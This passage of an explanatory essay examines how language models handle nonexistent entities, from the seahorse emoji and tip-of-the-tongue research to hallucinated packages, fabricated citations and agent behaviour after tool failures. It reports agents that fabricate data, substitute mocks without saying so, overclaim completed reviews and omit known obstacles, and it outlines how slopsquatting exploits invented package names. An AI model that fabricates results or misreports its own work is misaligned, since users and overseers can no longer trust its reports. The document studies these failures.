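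The medical style of the preprints may also have helped. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts and found that safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language.

Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and news outlets have covered the hoax widely. As with the seahorse emoji, a chatbot that gives the right answer today may only be repeating that coverage.

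## What happens when a model tries to produce something that does not exist

A model that believes a nonexistent thing is real may then have to produce it. If the thing is a software package, nothing goes wrong immediately, because the model can spell any plausible name and the result looks real. But emoji are a fixed set that doesn't include a seahorse, so a model that tries to print one can only print something else. The mistake is visible at once, and researchers can look inside the network to see how it happened. The closest human experience is being sure that one knows a word but being unable to say it.

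### Words on the tip of the tongue

In a *tip-of-the-tongue state*, a person cannot recall a word but feels certain of knowing it and expects it to come at any moment. Psychologists had little more than anecdotes about this state until Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon*, found a way to induce it. They read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan", a flat-bottomed wooden boat. Before hearing the word, students who felt on the verge of recalling it filled in a form asking for its first letter, its number of syllables and any other words that had come to mind.

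The students reported 360 of these states. In 233 of them, they either recognised the word when they heard it or recalled another word they had been looking for. In those cases, they gave the right first letter 57 per cent of the time, and the right number of syllables equally often. Students searching for "sampan" thought of words that sounded like it, such as "Saipan" and "sarong", and words with a related meaning, such as "barge" and "houseboat". Across all the targets, the similar-sounding words shared the target's first letter 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for words with a related meaning.

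Brown and McNeill concluded that people can recall the general shape of a word before they can recall the word. But the book chapter *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* points out that they did not ask students to guess about words that were not on the tip of their tongue. A 1974 experiment made this comparison and found more correct details during tip-of-the-tongue states. Most studies since then have divided the number of correct details by the number of questions, which favours frequent guessing. Suppose people are asked 100 questions in each state. If they get 5 of 50 guesses right in one state and 1 of 10 right in the other, the first state yields five times as many correct details, though the guesses are no more accurate. When Huebert and colleagues (2023) divided by the number of guesses instead, the advantage of tip-of-the-tongue states disappeared.

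Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* describes experiments by the psychologist Anne Cleary and others with similar results. People guessed the first letter correctly about 11 per cent of the time in a tip-of-the-tongue state and 8 per cent otherwise, but they believed their guess was right 58 per cent of the time in that state and 7 per cent otherwise. The feeling is much weaker evidence than it seems to the person who has it, though it carries some information. Earlier research found that people picked the right answer from a list more often after such a state (55 per cent against 42). The 57 per cent in the original experiment may be so high partly because it covers only words that the students turned out to know.

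Producing a word seems to take two steps, finding the concept and then finding its sound, and the second step can fail. One of the two researchers who ran the 1966 experiment had once tried to recall a street called Cornish and could think only of Congress, Corinth and Concord. *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* describes two explanations for such failures. According to the *blocking hypothesis*, similar-sounding words get in the way of the right one. According to the *transmission deficit hypothesis*, the link between the meaning and the sound is too weak to activate the whole word, and the wrong names come up because they share the part that is active.

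*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research showing that hearing part of the word often ends a tip-of-the-tongue state, and that the first sound works best. The transmission deficit hypothesis explains this easily, since the cue supplies some of the missing activation. Blocking could explain it when the cue rules out the intruding words, but "Co" would not have ruled out Congress, Corinth or Concord. Researchers still disagree about the two hypotheses, but both assume that the person has the word somewhere in memory.

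### The same feeling when there is no word

People can also feel that a word is on the tip of their tongue when there is nothing to recall. In *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, Schwartz (1998) showed participants pictures of fictional animals, some with names and some without. Some participants later had this feeling about animals whose names they had never been told. In a second experiment, 31 people answered general-knowledge questions, a few of which had no correct answer. All 31 had at least one *illusory tip-of-the-tongue state*.

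A monitor that detected the word itself could not produce this result. In *Do We Know What We Know?*, Hagood, Pierre and Fulton describe Schwartz's alternative, that people infer they are close to an answer partly from other evidence, including what they think they ought to know. Cleary suggests that people may notice that a question is familiar, take this as a sign that something relevant is in memory, and start to search. Both ideas resemble the cue-familiarity account of the feeling of knowing.

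In 127 unresolved states, Brown and McNeill's students rejected the word on the list and could not find another. Some of these states may have been illusory too, but people often recall a word hours later, so an unresolved state doesn't show that the word is missing. The feeling alone doesn't show whether a state is illusory either, though its details may help. In *The phenomenology of real and illusory tip-of-the-tongue states*, Schwartz, Travis and colleagues (2000) had people separate states in which recall felt imminent from those in which it did not, and found some differences in how well people remembered the answers.

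An illusory state is the closest human match to a model's attempt to print a seahorse emoji. In both cases the meaning is clear and the parts are familiar, but no matching word or emoji exists. But a person in this state usually says nothing, or offers a word while knowing that it is wrong, as with Corinth and Concord. William James wrote in 1890 that a forgotten name leaves a gap that makes us reject wrong names immediately. A transformer has no such gap, and its last step always produces a token, however poorly it fits. The human state is also by definition a feeling, which researchers know about only from people's reports, and a wrong emoji doesn't imply that the model has one.

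### Reading the layers before the last one

In people, psychologists have to infer what happens between the meaning and the word. In a model, they can read the vectors. The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), does this with the model's own final step. "Logits" are the scores that a model gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities. Normally the model calculates them once, after the last layer. The logit lens calculates them after every layer:

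score of token t after layer ℓ = u(t) · N(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, u(t) is the output vector of token t, and N is the rescaling that the model applies before its final comparison. The method can work because each layer adds to the same vector, so the vector may already resemble a token's output vector long before the last layer. nostalgebraist tried the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one.

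According to the post, the lens shows only some of what is going on. An intermediate vector can contain information that doesn't resemble any output vector, especially in early layers. A later method, the *tuned lens*, trains a small translator for each layer to reduce this problem.

More elaborate lenses have their own problems. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an attempt to reproduce a newer one. In one comparison, the new lens scored higher at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across all the prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic filler. It had scored well by favouring tokens that are common everywhere. A "seahorse" reading is therefore informative only if the same lens produces something else when the question is about dolphins.

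### How "seahorse" plus "emoji" becomes a fish

Theia Vogel applied the logit lens to the seahorse emoji in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). In Vogel's account, most of the network works as it would for an emoji that exists. To print a fish emoji, the layers build a vector that combines "fish" with "emoji", and the final comparison finds a matching output. To print a seahorse emoji, they combine "seahorse" with "emoji", but no output matches, so the final comparison returns a nearby one.

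Brian Huang, in an explanation reproduced in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, compares this combination to word2vec, an older method of turning words into vectors. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This kind of addition works equally well whether or not the combination exists.

In an invented example, each vector has three numbers, which measure how strongly it relates to the sea, to horses and to emoji. Halfway through the network, the residual stream is (1, 1, 0), which represents "seahorse". Later layers add (2, 1, 3), which gives (3, 2, 3), or "seahorse emoji".

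| Token | Output vector | Score halfway | Final score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "fish" | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2.8% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 20.6% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 20.6% |
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 6 | 56.0% |

The tropical fish, for instance, gets a final score of 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 6. The logit lens would show the word "seahorse" ranked first halfway through and a fish emoji ranked first at the end. If a seahorse emoji existed, with the output vector (1, 1, 1), it would score 8 and have a probability of 80.5 per cent.

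Now suppose a user asks for a tropical fish emoji, and the layers build (3, 0, 3). The fish again scores 6. Its score is the same whether the match is complete or partial, and the final step requires no minimum score. But the other three tokens now score only 3 each, so the fish has a probability of 87 per cent instead of 56.

The account fits Claude Sonnet 4's output in the Futurism exchange, where the unicorn matches the "horse" in "seahorse" and the wave matches the "sea". Two emoji from one conversation are weak evidence, though, and the logit lens can't show that this combination causes the wrong emoji because it reads vectors without changing them. Steering could test this by subtracting the direction for "sea" just before the emoji, which should make horses and unicorns more likely. Subtracting the direction for "horse" should make fish and waves more likely.

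Vogel's post on vgel.me opens with questions to GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models that made the error famous. The logit lens can't be used on them because it needs a model's internal vectors, which the companies behind these three do not publish. The explanation for their behavior is therefore inferred from the model Vogel did examine, which has open weights. The inference is reasonable because all of these models produce tokens in much the same way.

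Vogel's analysis explains why models print the wrong emoji better than it explains why they believe a seahorse emoji exists. A model can agree that the emoji exists just by printing "yes". In a comparison of models by the company Opper, also titled *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5 affirmed the emoji and told users to search for "seahorse" on their emoji keyboards. A model that answers this way doesn't have to produce the emoji, so it never prints a wrong one that would contradict its claim. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 correctly denied that the emoji exists.

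### Why "there is no seahorse token" is not enough

Many emoji that models print correctly have no token of their own. Computers store a typical emoji as four bytes, and models can build it from tokens that stand for one or more of those bytes. It is therefore misleading to say, as people often do for short, that a model fails to print a seahorse emoji because its vocabulary has no token for one.

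| Emoji | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Tropical fish | F0 9F 90 A0 |
| Dolphin | F0 9F 90 AC |
| Horse face | F0 9F 90 B4 |
| Unicorn | F0 9F A6 84 |

A model with tokens for all the individual bytes can spell any emoji, including future ones. Such a model trained in 2025 already had every token it needed to print the new pickle emoji, but no document could have taught it the right order. No model can print a seahorse emoji, even with all those tokens, because Unicode has never defined one and so there is no right order to learn. Unicode could give the seahorse its own number or define it as a sequence of existing characters, as it did for the polar bear (a bear, an invisible joining character and a snowflake), but it has done neither.

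The toy example has a single choice between complete emoji, but a model that spells an emoji in bytes over several tokens makes a series of smaller choices. All four emoji in the table begin with F0 9F, so the model can start printing a "seahorse" with tokens that would be correct for nearly any emoji. By the time it has to choose between animals, it is already committed to printing an emoji. If the next byte is 90, it can still finish with a fish, a dolphin or a horse, but not a unicorn. The number of separate choices depends on how the model's tokeniser groups the bytes.

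The error occurs only when the model treats the emoji as real, no sequence of tokens spells it, and the final step outputs a partial match. If the model didn't treat the emoji as real, it would answer that no such emoji exists, and if a sequence of tokens did spell the emoji, the model would print it.

For most nonexistent entities, the second condition does not hold. A model asked to recommend a package can write "fastjson-helpers" whether or not anyone has registered it, and a made-up surname or paper title is as easy to spell as a real one. The output is then exactly what the model was trying to produce, with no visible error, such as an emoji of the wrong animal, to alert the reader. The seahorse emoji is famous because models fail so visibly to produce it, and in that respect it is a poor guide to other false beliefs about what exists.

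### When one token is enough to find the answer

Models also fail to produce things that do exist, and some of these failures look much more like an ordinary tip-of-the-tongue state. Sok and colleagues adapted first-sound cues to study them. They asked 16 open-weight models (270 million to 72 billion parameters) questions from three collections of English trivia and search queries. Whenever a model got a question wrong, they started its reply with the first token of the correct answer and let it continue, a method they call *First-Token Cueing*. Their main results exclude single-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

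A one-token cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, and between 40 and 50 per cent in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of their errors. A random token lowered accuracy in every model. In additional tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a general opening phrase made no difference.

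One objection is that a cue gives information away. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues addressed this in two ways.

The researchers first checked whether models could reach the same answers without a cue, by having them reason step by step 16 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of the 16 attempts was right for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62 and 47 per cent. The models could therefore produce most of the corrected answers without the cue, although they would have had no way to identify which of the 16 attempts was right.

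They then took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices, and paired them by type of answer. For each question, they started the answer once with its correct first token and once with its partner's, so an answer that should be "Paris" might also start with the "L" of "London". They chose pairs in which the model had given the two tokens about the same probability. If the first token merely narrowed down the options, the model should have continued both starts with equal confidence. The four models continued the correct one more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases.

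This is good evidence that the models had stored something about the answer, but the preference is modest. The models also readily followed wrong cues. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74 per cent of questions after a correct cue and on 78 per cent after an incorrect one. Models could rarely use their preference to find the answer on their own. When Llama tried 36 possible first characters, it usually continued the correct one more confidently than most others, but less confidently than the wrong start it had originally favoured.

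Sok and colleagues present the tip-of-the-tongue state as an analogy, not as a shared mechanism. A token can be a whole word, so the first token may reveal far more than a first sound. The first-token cue helped less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. For an emoji spelled in bytes, the first token may reveal only that the answer is an emoji, so the method would help little even with an emoji that exists.

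### Stored facts that a model cannot reach

Cueing corrects a model's error but does not directly show whether the model has learned the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. It measures storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club).

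To test storage, which they call *encoding*, they gave the model the text of the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears. The model either continued the text or answered a question about what came next, without reasoning first. To test knowledge, they left out the article and asked four questions: two in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). Each model answered everything eight times. A question's grade was

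g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and the model passed if g was above 0.5. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed *at least one* of the two storage tests, and as known if it passed *all four* questions.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a person who, with effort, recalls a word on the tip of their tongue.

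Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because it is much harder to pass four tests than one out of two. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass all four for only 66 per cent of facts. The researchers chose this contrast because they think knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. But the model may still sometimes recall a fact that falls in the gap.

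Other results are harder to explain in this way. Leading models had encoded obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state likewise recognise a word they cannot produce.

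The findings concern facts from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. They do not imply that leading models have encoded 95 per cent of all package names or species.

### Telling a lost answer from a missing one

The contrast with the seahorse emoji suggests a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. A cue or more reasoning can help a model recall an answer it has stored, but if the thing does not exist, the only correct result is for the model to conclude that it doesn't.

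A model that tries harder to recall something that does not exist will still produce an answer. Models continue a wrong cue about as readily as a right one, so they would probably complete an invented person's birthplace from a first token. Reasoning has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues found that models sometimes reason their way to a correct answer that they had not encoded, and they warn that relying on such inferences may encourage hallucination. A model can only infer what an invented term means from the parts of its name. This may be why the reasoning models in PhantomBench described so many terms whose existence they would have denied if asked.

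A failed attempt is also weak evidence that the thing is unreal. Suppose half the questions a model cannot answer without reasoning are about real things and half are about unreal ones, and reasoning lets it answer half of those about real things. If reasoning fails, the chance that the thing is unreal rises only from 50 to 67 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that someone can tell whether reasoning has succeeded, which normally requires knowing the answer.

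The model's uncertainty about its next token is easier to measure, because it needs no answer key. The usual measure is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In the toy example, it is 1.55 bits for the seahorse emoji and 0.76 bits for the tropical fish. The seahorse has the higher value because several tokens each match it partly.

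Small changes can hide this difference. If the layers had given more weight to "sea" and built (4, 1, 3), the fish emoji would have had a probability of 81 per cent, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. That is close to the value for a real emoji, but the answer is still wrong. The result also depends on which token is measured. Sok and colleagues found that uncertainty about factual answers is greatest at the first token, but when a model prints an emoji in bytes, uncertainty may be very low at the first token and rise only when the model has to choose the animal.

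High entropy is also ambiguous, because it can indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong but not whether a right one exists. Across the 16 models, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher first-token entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 60 to 85 per cent of the time. All of those questions had real answers, so the high entropy that might reveal a nonexistent entity also occurs when a model fails to recall a real fact.

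Neither Sok and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues asked about nonexistent things, so neither study tests the difference directly. To test it, Calderon and colleagues would also need to change their scoring, which leaves out responses that do not attempt an answer. Those responses may be the correct ones when the entity is invented.

The paired cues are a good starting point for such a test. Researchers could write a second version of each real question about an invented entity of the same kind, replacing the 1900 Olympics, for example, with an equally plausible event that never took place. They would then start the answers to both versions with the same two cues, "P" for Paris and "L" for London. The model should continue "P" more confidently on the real question, as it did in 60 to 67 per cent of the original pairs, and have no consistent preference on the invented one. If it also favoured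 "P" on the invented question, the preference would come from something other than a stored fact, such as an association between Paris and big events. That would weaken the evidence that models recognise answers they fail to produce.

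## How models act on false beliefs in code, citations and agent work

Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge can go to get one and find out that there isn't any. A chatbot that only answers questions seldom acts on its beliefs in a way that tests them. But models also write software, compile bibliographies and work as *agents*, which run commands, open files and call other programs. In such work, a model may try to install, cite or open something that doesn't exist, and people may rely on it before anyone discovers the mistake.

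### Requests for software that does not exist

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install *packages*, bundles of reusable code, from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) and crates.io (for Rust). Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested what models do when a programmer asks for code that depends on something unreal. They wrote 270 requests of three kinds:

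- theoretical impossibilities, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory
- plausible things that do not exist, such as a package, a compiler flag or a version
- a mixed group that includes misspelled package names, JavaScript libraries requested in Python, and textbook problems with a twist

They also wrote 91 solvable controls with as few changes as possible, such as replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. They gave all the requests to 17 open-weight models and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the responses. Its verdicts matched human labels for 94 per cent of a sample of 138.

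The models answered the 270 requests with code based on something that does not exist 54 per cent of the time and refused 31 per cent of the time. The other 15 per cent were sound answers, such as code that used the correct spelling of a misspelled package. MiniMax-M3 wrote code based on something that does not exist least often, at 23 per cent, and CodeLlama 7B did so most often, at 90 per cent.

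Sixteen of the 17 models failed on a request that named "dotenv-vault-lite", an npm package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip for it. Even MiniMax-M3 attributed another invented package to Microsoft, which gives a programmer less reason to check the registry.

Larger models did better, but much more so on theory than on names.

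| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason is that many textbooks explain why a famous impossible task is impossible, while nothing in the training data states that nobody has published "dotenv-vault-lite". A larger model can learn more from the textbooks, but it still has to infer that the package doesn't exist from the lack of any mention of it. The comparison is imperfect because the models of up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form and the larger ones ran at full precision.

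Models failed on 14 per cent of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94 per cent of those with an invented npm package. Unlike people who fall for the Moses illusion, the models were not misled by the resemblance to a real name. But they may not have detected the misspelling. The correct spelling is so common in code that a model may produce it by default, and Dasu and colleagues count that as a correct answer.

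The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so nearly all of them could refuse more often before rejecting many real packages. If those requests mostly name well-known packages, it is unclear how much more often they could refuse. In PhantomBench, models that often abstained on invented names also tended to abstain on rare real ones.

### Warnings and working code

About 66 per cent of the bad responses were confident fabrications, meaning complete code with no caveat. Another 19 per cent included a warning that the item might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still provided the code. A further 13 per cent solved a different task without noting the change. These shares are approximate, because the judge's labels for the type of response matched the human labels only 67 per cent of the time.

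A response with a warning is not a hallucination as defined here, but the warning is in the text around the code, so a programmer who copies only the code loses it. Such responses are also evidence that monitoring worked but control failed. They made up 29 per cent of the bad responses from the three best models and 4 per cent of those from the two oldest.

When a coding request named a plausible but nonexistent thing, 77 per cent of the bad responses tried to install, import or call something missing. That code fails before it does anything, unless a stranger has registered the name. In 18 per cent, the code used only real components and could run normally, but a comment, a function name or the explanation attached the fictional name to it. A programmer may then believe the ordinary code is a "hardened" or "fast" component, and checking the registry will not reveal the mistake.

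Failure rates here also varied with the wording of the request. Models failed on 64 per cent of requests that presented the task as an example for internal documentation and on 43 per cent of those from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for the type of task.

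### Names that models invent themselves

In those tests the user supplied the fictional name. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent one unprompted. The researchers collected popular programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and had a model write further tasks based on descriptions of real packages. From these, 16 models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those named by open-source models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

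Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025) reports that 43 per cent of the hallucinations recurred across multiple queries. Random error would rarely produce this. If a model picked each invented name from 200,000 equally likely ones, a particular name would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of recurring in the next ten picks. Frequent recurrence means that the model gives a few wrong names a high probability whenever a certain need arises, which is what it means to be disposed to use a nonexistent entity.

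Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best commercial models of 2024 had done about as well, so the main change was that an open-weight model, DeepSeek, had caught up with them.

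All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are fewer than 5 per cent of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 42 per cent of all mentions of invented packages. Churilov put each question to each model only once, so the repetition doesn't come from asking a model the same question again. The overlap resembles the Mandela effect, although the models may simply have learned from the same web pages, such as tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a registered package.

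Invented package names are easy to overcount because Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some of these correct references as inventions and reported rates of 4.6 to 6.1 per cent. The new figures come from checking every name twice against the live registries, at least 12 hours apart.

Churilov's study and the one by Dasu and colleagues both tested DeepSeek-V3.2. Fewer than one in 20 of the packages it chose itself were invented, but it accepted all 22 of the invented npm and Rust packages named in requests. A model that rarely invents names may therefore still accept a false one from a user, a document or another agent.

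The two studies also differ on whether models do worse with Python or JavaScript. In one, models invented more Python packages than JavaScript ones. In the other, they accepted 94 per cent of invented npm packages from a user, compared with 63 per cent of invented Python modules. One explanation is that npm has about 4.2 million packages and PyPI about 857,000, and in a larger registry an unfamiliar name is weaker evidence that a package doesn't exist.

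### How a stranger can register the name

Recurring invented names create a security problem called *slopsquatting*. An attacker asks a model many programming questions, checks which of the packages it suggests are missing from the registry, and uploads malicious code under one of those names. A programmer who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. Uploading is free, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews first-time uploads. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the 2026 study costs about $1,160.

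Once someone registers a package name that a model made up, the model is right that the package exists but still wrong about what it does. Checking only whether a name is in the registry will therefore miss the most dangerous cases, as Spracklen and colleagues pointed out. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the packages their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

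The name a model recommends can also match a real package by accident. One model in Dasu and colleagues' study recommended "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals. The real pywfm is unrelated machine-learning software from 2015.

How often attackers exploit invented names is less certain. Churilov was able to estimate this because the list of names that all the models invented became public by accident on 30 April 2026. By 7 November, somebody had registered about 1 per cent of both the published names and the names that had stayed private. The study was so small that it could reliably detect only a rise to about 10 per cent, so it can't rule out a moderate effect of publication.

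People registered 25 of the 2,282 names in those six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, and another was an empty placeholder. Researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them, so registration alone does not reveal a motive. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Those packages once existed, so a model may have learned their names from genuine but outdated documents.

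### References assembled from real parts

An early court case involving invented citations was *Mata v. Avianca*, in a New York federal court in 2023. Lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large counts of fabricated references in research papers. Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000 hallucinated references appeared in four collections of papers in 2025 alone. Both studies found a marked rise, but their totals are not directly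 comparable because the first is a count of references found in one field and the second is an estimate for several collections.

Software that looks for invented references also flags many that are real or just carelessly written. Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the confirmed number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Those 9,000 still needed checking by hand, so they should not all be counted as fabricated.

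Expert readers also miss fabricated citations. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, and its staff confirmed 100 probable hallucinations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five reviewers had read each paper.

Invented references are convincing because most of their parts can be real. As a model writes a reference, each part makes some continuations more likely. If the subject is false memories in children, the surnames of psychologists who study them become likely. After those names, the model is likely to write a title in the style of their papers, perhaps a short phrase, a colon and a description of the experiment. It is then likely to name a journal that publishes such work and to follow that journal's format for volume and page numbers. Each part can be a good prediction even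 if no paper matches the whole reference.

The journal name in a citation is fairly predictable from the subject, but a DOI, the code that identifies a publication online, often contains an arbitrary string of digits that is hard to guess. This would explain why the DOI was consistently the least accurate field in references that models generated for 931 papers, a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch reported in *MuninAI* (2026). A wrong DOI does not prove that a paper is invented, since the model may have named a real paper and guessed only the DOI.

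An invented reference may contain several familiar names, such as those of well-known authors and journals. These names may also weaken the model's own check against fabrication, as Andrej Karpathy's did when Claude credited him with a paper he did not write. Researchers could test this by asking for references that combine well-known or obscure authors with well-known or obscure journals, then measuring whether familiar names make known-entity features more active and fabrications more common.

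### What an agent does when the item is missing

An agent can discover that something is missing when a file system or registry returns an error. It can then drop the belief that the item exists and tell the user, or search again, which makes sense if the first attempt had a typo or looked in the wrong folder. It can also substitute something similar, create the missing item, or carry on without reporting that the item was missing.

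Substituting or creating a missing item is sometimes reasonable. Most users want a misspelled package name corrected, and programmers routinely build a "mock", a stand-in for a service that is not available yet. The user ends up with a false belief only if the agent presents the substitute as the original.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied the simplest case. They asked a model for a value that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and required it to call the tool. The tool returned the same useless result however many times the model called it. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false excuse, such as not having permission. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly when instructed to base its answer on the tool's result.

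| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", but the value was cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but the needed field was missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", but the data was out of date | 18.6% |
| "OK", but the value was garbled | 23.3% |
| "OK", but the value was blacked out | 45.3% |

A plain error message was enough to prevent the problem, but the model often went wrong when it had to infer the failure itself. This is encouraging for invented packages, because a registry returns an error for a name it doesn't have. It is less encouraging for invented people, customers or papers, because a database search for them usually returns no results rather than an error.

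The model could recognise most of the hidden failures too. When Sethi and colleagues added a sentence requiring it to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent, and the labels were correct more than 99 per cent of the time. The model evidently had the information but did not use it in its answer until the instructions gave it a place to report failure.

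Agents do worse when they have to deliver a finished product. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested models on research tasks that were missing something essential. In three scenarios the data file was empty, and every model generated synthetic data and wrote a substantive report about it. In one of these, the file had nine column headings and no rows, and Claude did not disclose that it had made up the data. Another seven scenarios required a call to an outside service, and six of the seven models substituted a mock.

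These agents may not have falsely believed that the data existed. An agent that fills an empty file acts as if the data is missing, but its report leads the reader to think the data exists. This is closer to deception than to error, by the definition given at the start. Training that rewards finished work may also produce this behavior, which would not require the model to represent the reader's beliefs.

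The nonexistent thing can also be work that an agent claims to have done. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that an earlier test, MLR-Bench, found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of the cases it inspected. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, and the agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. Where a report claimed a full review, the agent's own record of which files it had opened contradicted the claim.

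Recent models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The system card's highlights, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), call these "known obstacles". By that description, the agent stops believing that the file exists but lets the user go on believing it. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, much as the required status line did for Gemini.

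## How models notice the error and why correction sometimes fails

An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error message from the registry, but a chatbot answering from memory gets no such message. It can still notice a mistake after writing it, because each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. For example, a model asked for a seahorse emoji can print a unicorn and then notice that it is the wrong emoji.

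### One reply, step by step

SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a website that puts the seahorse question to different models, published a typical reply from Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

1. The model claims that there is a seahorse emoji.
2. It prints a unicorn, because no output matches "seahorse emoji" and the final step selects a partial match.
3. It writes that this is a unicorn.
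4. It announces the actual seahorse emoji and prints a horse. It rejects the horse, then prints it twice more.
5. It states that Unicode has no official seahorse emoji.

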